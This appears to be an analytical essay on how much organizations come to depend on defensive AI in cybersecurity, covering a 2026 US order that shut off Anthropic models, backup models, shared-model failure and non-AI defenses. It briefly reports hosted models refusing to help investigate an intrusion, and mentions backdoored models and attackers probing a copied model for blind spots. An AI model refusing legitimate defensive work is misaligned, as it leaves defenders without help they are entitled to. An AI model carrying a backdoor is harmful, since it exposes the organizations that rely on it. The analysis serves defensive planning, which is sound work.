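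Automated response protects a company only while the system is running. If the system stopped, a company with night staff could go back to having them approve each step. A company that never had night staff would be at least as exposed as it was before it bought the system, and more exposed if attacks had become faster since then.

| System | Stopgap for a month | Could most users manage? |
|---|---|---|
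| Email spam filters | Accept mail only from known senders | No, because businesses would lose mail from new customers |
| Card-fraud checks | Block or delay many more payments | No |
| AI vulnerability finding | Hold back new code, and use older tools and human testers | Yes, for now |
| Automated response | Put people on duty around the clock | Large companies could, but most small ones couldn't |

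The last two answers are rough. A company could check its own answer by switching off its defensive AI for a weekend while staff stood ready to take over. A bank could exempt a small random sample of low-value payments from its AI checks and count the extra fraud.

Some uses of AI in security barely affect safety. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that experts told operators of industrial equipment they didn't need Mythos. One of them, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint, described using language models to make writing reports of hundreds of pages less tedious. Losing that help for a month would add many hours of work but let in few attackers.

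### Why reliance might spread

The argument that wide access to capable models will lead to reliance has three premises:

1. Attacks become too fast and too numerous for people to handle.
2. Each defender who adopts AI pushes attackers toward those who haven't.
3. As AI takes over the work, people lose the skill to do it.

The premise about speed and volume is true of email, since no workforce could read 10 million messages a minute, but it is only partly true of break-ins. TechNadu's *Cybersecurity Roundup* summarizes a study by the telecom company Verizon of more than 31,000 security incidents. The study found that attackers increasingly used AI to exploit software flaws within hours, and that 31% of breaches began with such a flaw, exceeding the share that began with stolen passwords for the first time. But automatic updates can stop many of those attacks without AI, and the other 69%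 of breaches began in other ways.

If attackers move from companies that use defensive AI to those that don't, each company that adopts it increases the pressure on the rest to do the same. Suppose 100 similar companies face a total of 100 attacks a month, and attackers avoid every company that has adopted AI. When half have adopted it, each of the others faces two attacks a month on average instead of one. When 80 have adopted it, each of the others faces five, and when 95 have, each faces 20.

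Criminals have moved in this way in response to better payment security. Chips on payment cards made cloned cards nearly useless in British shops, and UK Finance finds that criminals now typically use cloned cards in countries that haven't adopted chips. Other criminals have turned to tricking victims into sending money themselves. Losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million, while losses from payments that customers hadn't authorized fell 5%. Which? suggests that fraudsters may also be making smaller purchases to avoid the banks' attention. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

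However, not all of the fraud moved elsewhere. Card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending between 2016 and 2025. Chips don't use AI, so the example also suggests that displacement pushes companies to adopt whatever defense works, whether or not it uses AI. Some uses of AI even protect companies that haven't adopted it, as when a software maker uses it to find a flaw and sends the fix to all its customers.

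There is little direct evidence on whether security workers lose skill when they rely on AI, but a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland found signs that doctors do. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall.

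Employers can maintain their staff's skills by making them use those skills. British banks train branch staff to notice customers who may be in the middle of a scam and to call the police. In 2025 this scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and stopped £58.8 million of fraud. Automated checks stop much more, but the scheme's total includes scams they would miss because the payment looks normal. Managers may cut such training when money is short, because the loss goes unnoticed until the automated system fails.

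The argument is therefore strongest for fast, high-volume work such as filtering messages and payments, where defenders already relied on AI before attackers had today's models. It is weaker for repairing software, because each fix reduces the work left to do.

### The June 2026 order

Companies that supply defensive AI can withdraw it, and governments can force them to. The US order of June 2026 came close to being a real test of how people would manage without the strongest models.

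| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to the public |

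The US government had apparently never used such powers to restrict AI models rather than chips or other hardware, according to The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models*. The government's letter did not include details of the security concern, and Anthropic had no time to warn its customers.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and some early partners kept Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco as two of them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join the program but then learned it would not get access. The order apparently didn't specify which existing members could keep the preview, so Anthropic had to decide.

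The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were also American. In a letter, the Commerce Department allowed access for "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies.

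The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, with no reported disaster. But the models had been out for only three days before that, so few customers could have built their defenses around them, and older models remained available. An order covering all of a supplier's models, after customers had used them for years, would be a much harder test.

The order also did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic found that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report.

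A European hospital with two American suppliers has less of a backup than it seems, because the US government could restrict both at once. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the cutoffs were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be about 0.25%, but if one government restricted both together, it would be 5%.

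Suppliers can also withdraw a single use of a model. In December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would no longer let anyone use Claude to look for ways to break encryption. Martin notes that the US National Security Agency had reportedly urged AI companies to limit such research. Researchers who look for weaknesses in encryption so that others can repair them also lost this use of Claude.

### Downloadable models as a backup

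A supplier cannot switch off a model that a defender has already downloaded. Hugging Face used a downloaded Chinese model to investigate an intrusion after hosted American models refused to help. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) uses this case to argue against banning Chinese models in the United States. A ban would have left the company with only the American models that had just refused. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later. A defender can reduce that risk by running the model on a machine with no internet connection and no authority to change other systems.

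A backup also needs hardware, and someone has to test it before an emergency. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records would therefore have to test it again.

Attackers can also use the models that defenders download as backups. A defender who saves a copy of a model that is already public doesn't give attackers anything new, but a developer who publishes a stronger model does. The need for a backup is therefore a good reason to keep copies of existing models and a weaker reason to publish better ones.

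A supplier could instead install a closed model on a trusted customer's own machines. The model would then keep working if the supplier's service failed, though a government could still order the customer to stop using it. Each extra copy would also give thieves another chance to steal the weights.

### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an AI system that misses 1% of attack methods, and an attacker tries the same method on all of them. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the attacker gets into about 10 hospitals. If all 1,000 use the same model, one method in 100 gets the attacker into every hospital and the rest fail. The average is 10 hospitals in both cases, but a country can treat patients elsewhere when 10 hospitals close, which it can't do if a flaw in the shared model closes all 1,000.

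An attacker who has a copy of the model can also search for its mistakes in private. If the model had a 1% chance of missing each new method, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of finding at least one that it misses, and 300 would give 95%.

A shared defense can also fail without an attacker, as happened in 2024 when CrowdStrike released a faulty update. A second system helps if it makes different mistakes. In the PayPal case, German banks' own checks caught suspicious payments that PayPal's filter had let through. A simple daily limit on money leaving an account may be a better backup than a second language model, because a message that deceives a model has no effect on the limit.

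Sharing a model has advantages too. When Google corrects Gmail's filter, it protects every user at once, including people who could never have built a filter themselves. If each hospital had its own model, a single correction would no longer protect them all, and some hospitals would end up with a worse model.

### Monitoring and money

A developer can't tell in advance which customers are attackers, so it has to monitor all of them. Anthropic admits that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose creates problems with customers. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, monitoring a service with 100 million users would flag about 100,000 innocent people.

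Monitoring AI services catches only the attackers who use them. To monitor people who run downloaded models, a government would have to watch rented servers and home computers, which would intrude much more on everyone else and be harder to justify.

Organizations that can't afford defensive AI may face more attacks as others adopt it. Subsidies, such as OpenAI's, help while they last. Once they end, a water utility that reorganized its security around free access might have to find the money for it or go back to methods its staff no longer practice.

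Compensation is another way to protect people who can't protect themselves. British rules require payment companies to reimburse many scam victims, and in the first year the companies repaid 88% of the losses the rules covered. This spreads the cost among all customers. But UK Finance points out that it doesn't stop the fraud, because criminals still keep the money. Compensation also can't make up for an emergency operation that a hospital had to cancel.

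### Defenses that work without running AI

The chip on a payment card shows how a defense can work without AI. For each payment in a shop, the chip calculates a new code from a secret key that never leaves the card. A thief who copies the magnetic stripe doesn't get the key. UK losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and would stay low even if every AI system stopped working. But chips did little to protect online and telephone purchases, where thieves need only the card's details. Losses on those purchases barely changed over the same period, from £432 million to £424 million.

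Several defenses could similarly reduce the need for AI in computer security:

| Defense | What it assumes | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software proved correct | The proof covers the right properties, and the hardware works | Write the proofs |
| Safer programming languages | Developers can replace the riskiest old code | Translate the code |
| Fewer connected systems | The owner can do without remote access | Find forgotten connections |
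| Offline fallbacks | Staff practice using them, and backups are recent | Very little |

Proving software correct has taken too much work for most projects. seL4, a small operating-system core, has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers needed roughly 20 person-years for the first proof, including building the tools. AI could greatly reduce that work. People wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small ordinary program can check each step of a finished proof.

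Safer languages can help even when developers leave most old code alone. Google began writing more of Android's new code in languages that prevent memory errors, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by those errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. These languages don't prevent other mistakes, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person because the programmer forgot to check who was asking.

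Disconnecting a system stops remote attacks but can make it less useful. A water company that cuts the remote controls for its pumps has to send an engineer whenever something goes wrong. An organization can instead stay connected and prepare an offline fallback. For instance, a hospital can keep printed medication lists and practice working from them. This works only if the staff can keep up on paper, which is easier for a day than for a month.

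Defenders may need AI to build these defenses but not to keep them running. This helps less with software that changes every week, because each change may need a new proof or another search for flaws. Pumps and medical devices change less often, so their owners have a better chance of using AI once and then doing without it.

### Defensive acceleration and societal adaptation

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader program in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, and it means speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack. These include sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software and tools that help people judge information. He prefers defenses that don't need a central authority to decide who the good people are. For example, clean air protects everyone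 in the room, and a proof of a program's security holds against every attacker.

This program assumes that people can speed up defense without also speeding up attack. That is reasonable for air filters but much less so for a model that finds software flaws. It also assumes that people will install what inventors produce. Many of the organizations most at risk don't install free updates, so they may need suppliers to build the protection in. Decentralized defenses have the advantage that no government can switch them off with one order, but for the same reason nobody can correct them all at once when they go wrong.

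*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, gives institutions a larger role. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It groups measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against ransomware, for example, governments could make ransoms harder to collect, hospitals could divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything, and insurers could pay for recovery. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

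The cycle depends on institutions finishing a round before attackers get the capability. With a release lag of four to seven months, a hospital may have time to divide its network or test its backups, but not to replace all its old software. The slowest projects therefore have to begin before anyone knows exactly which attacks will become easy. Until those projects are finished, the hospital will need other defenses, probably including AI.
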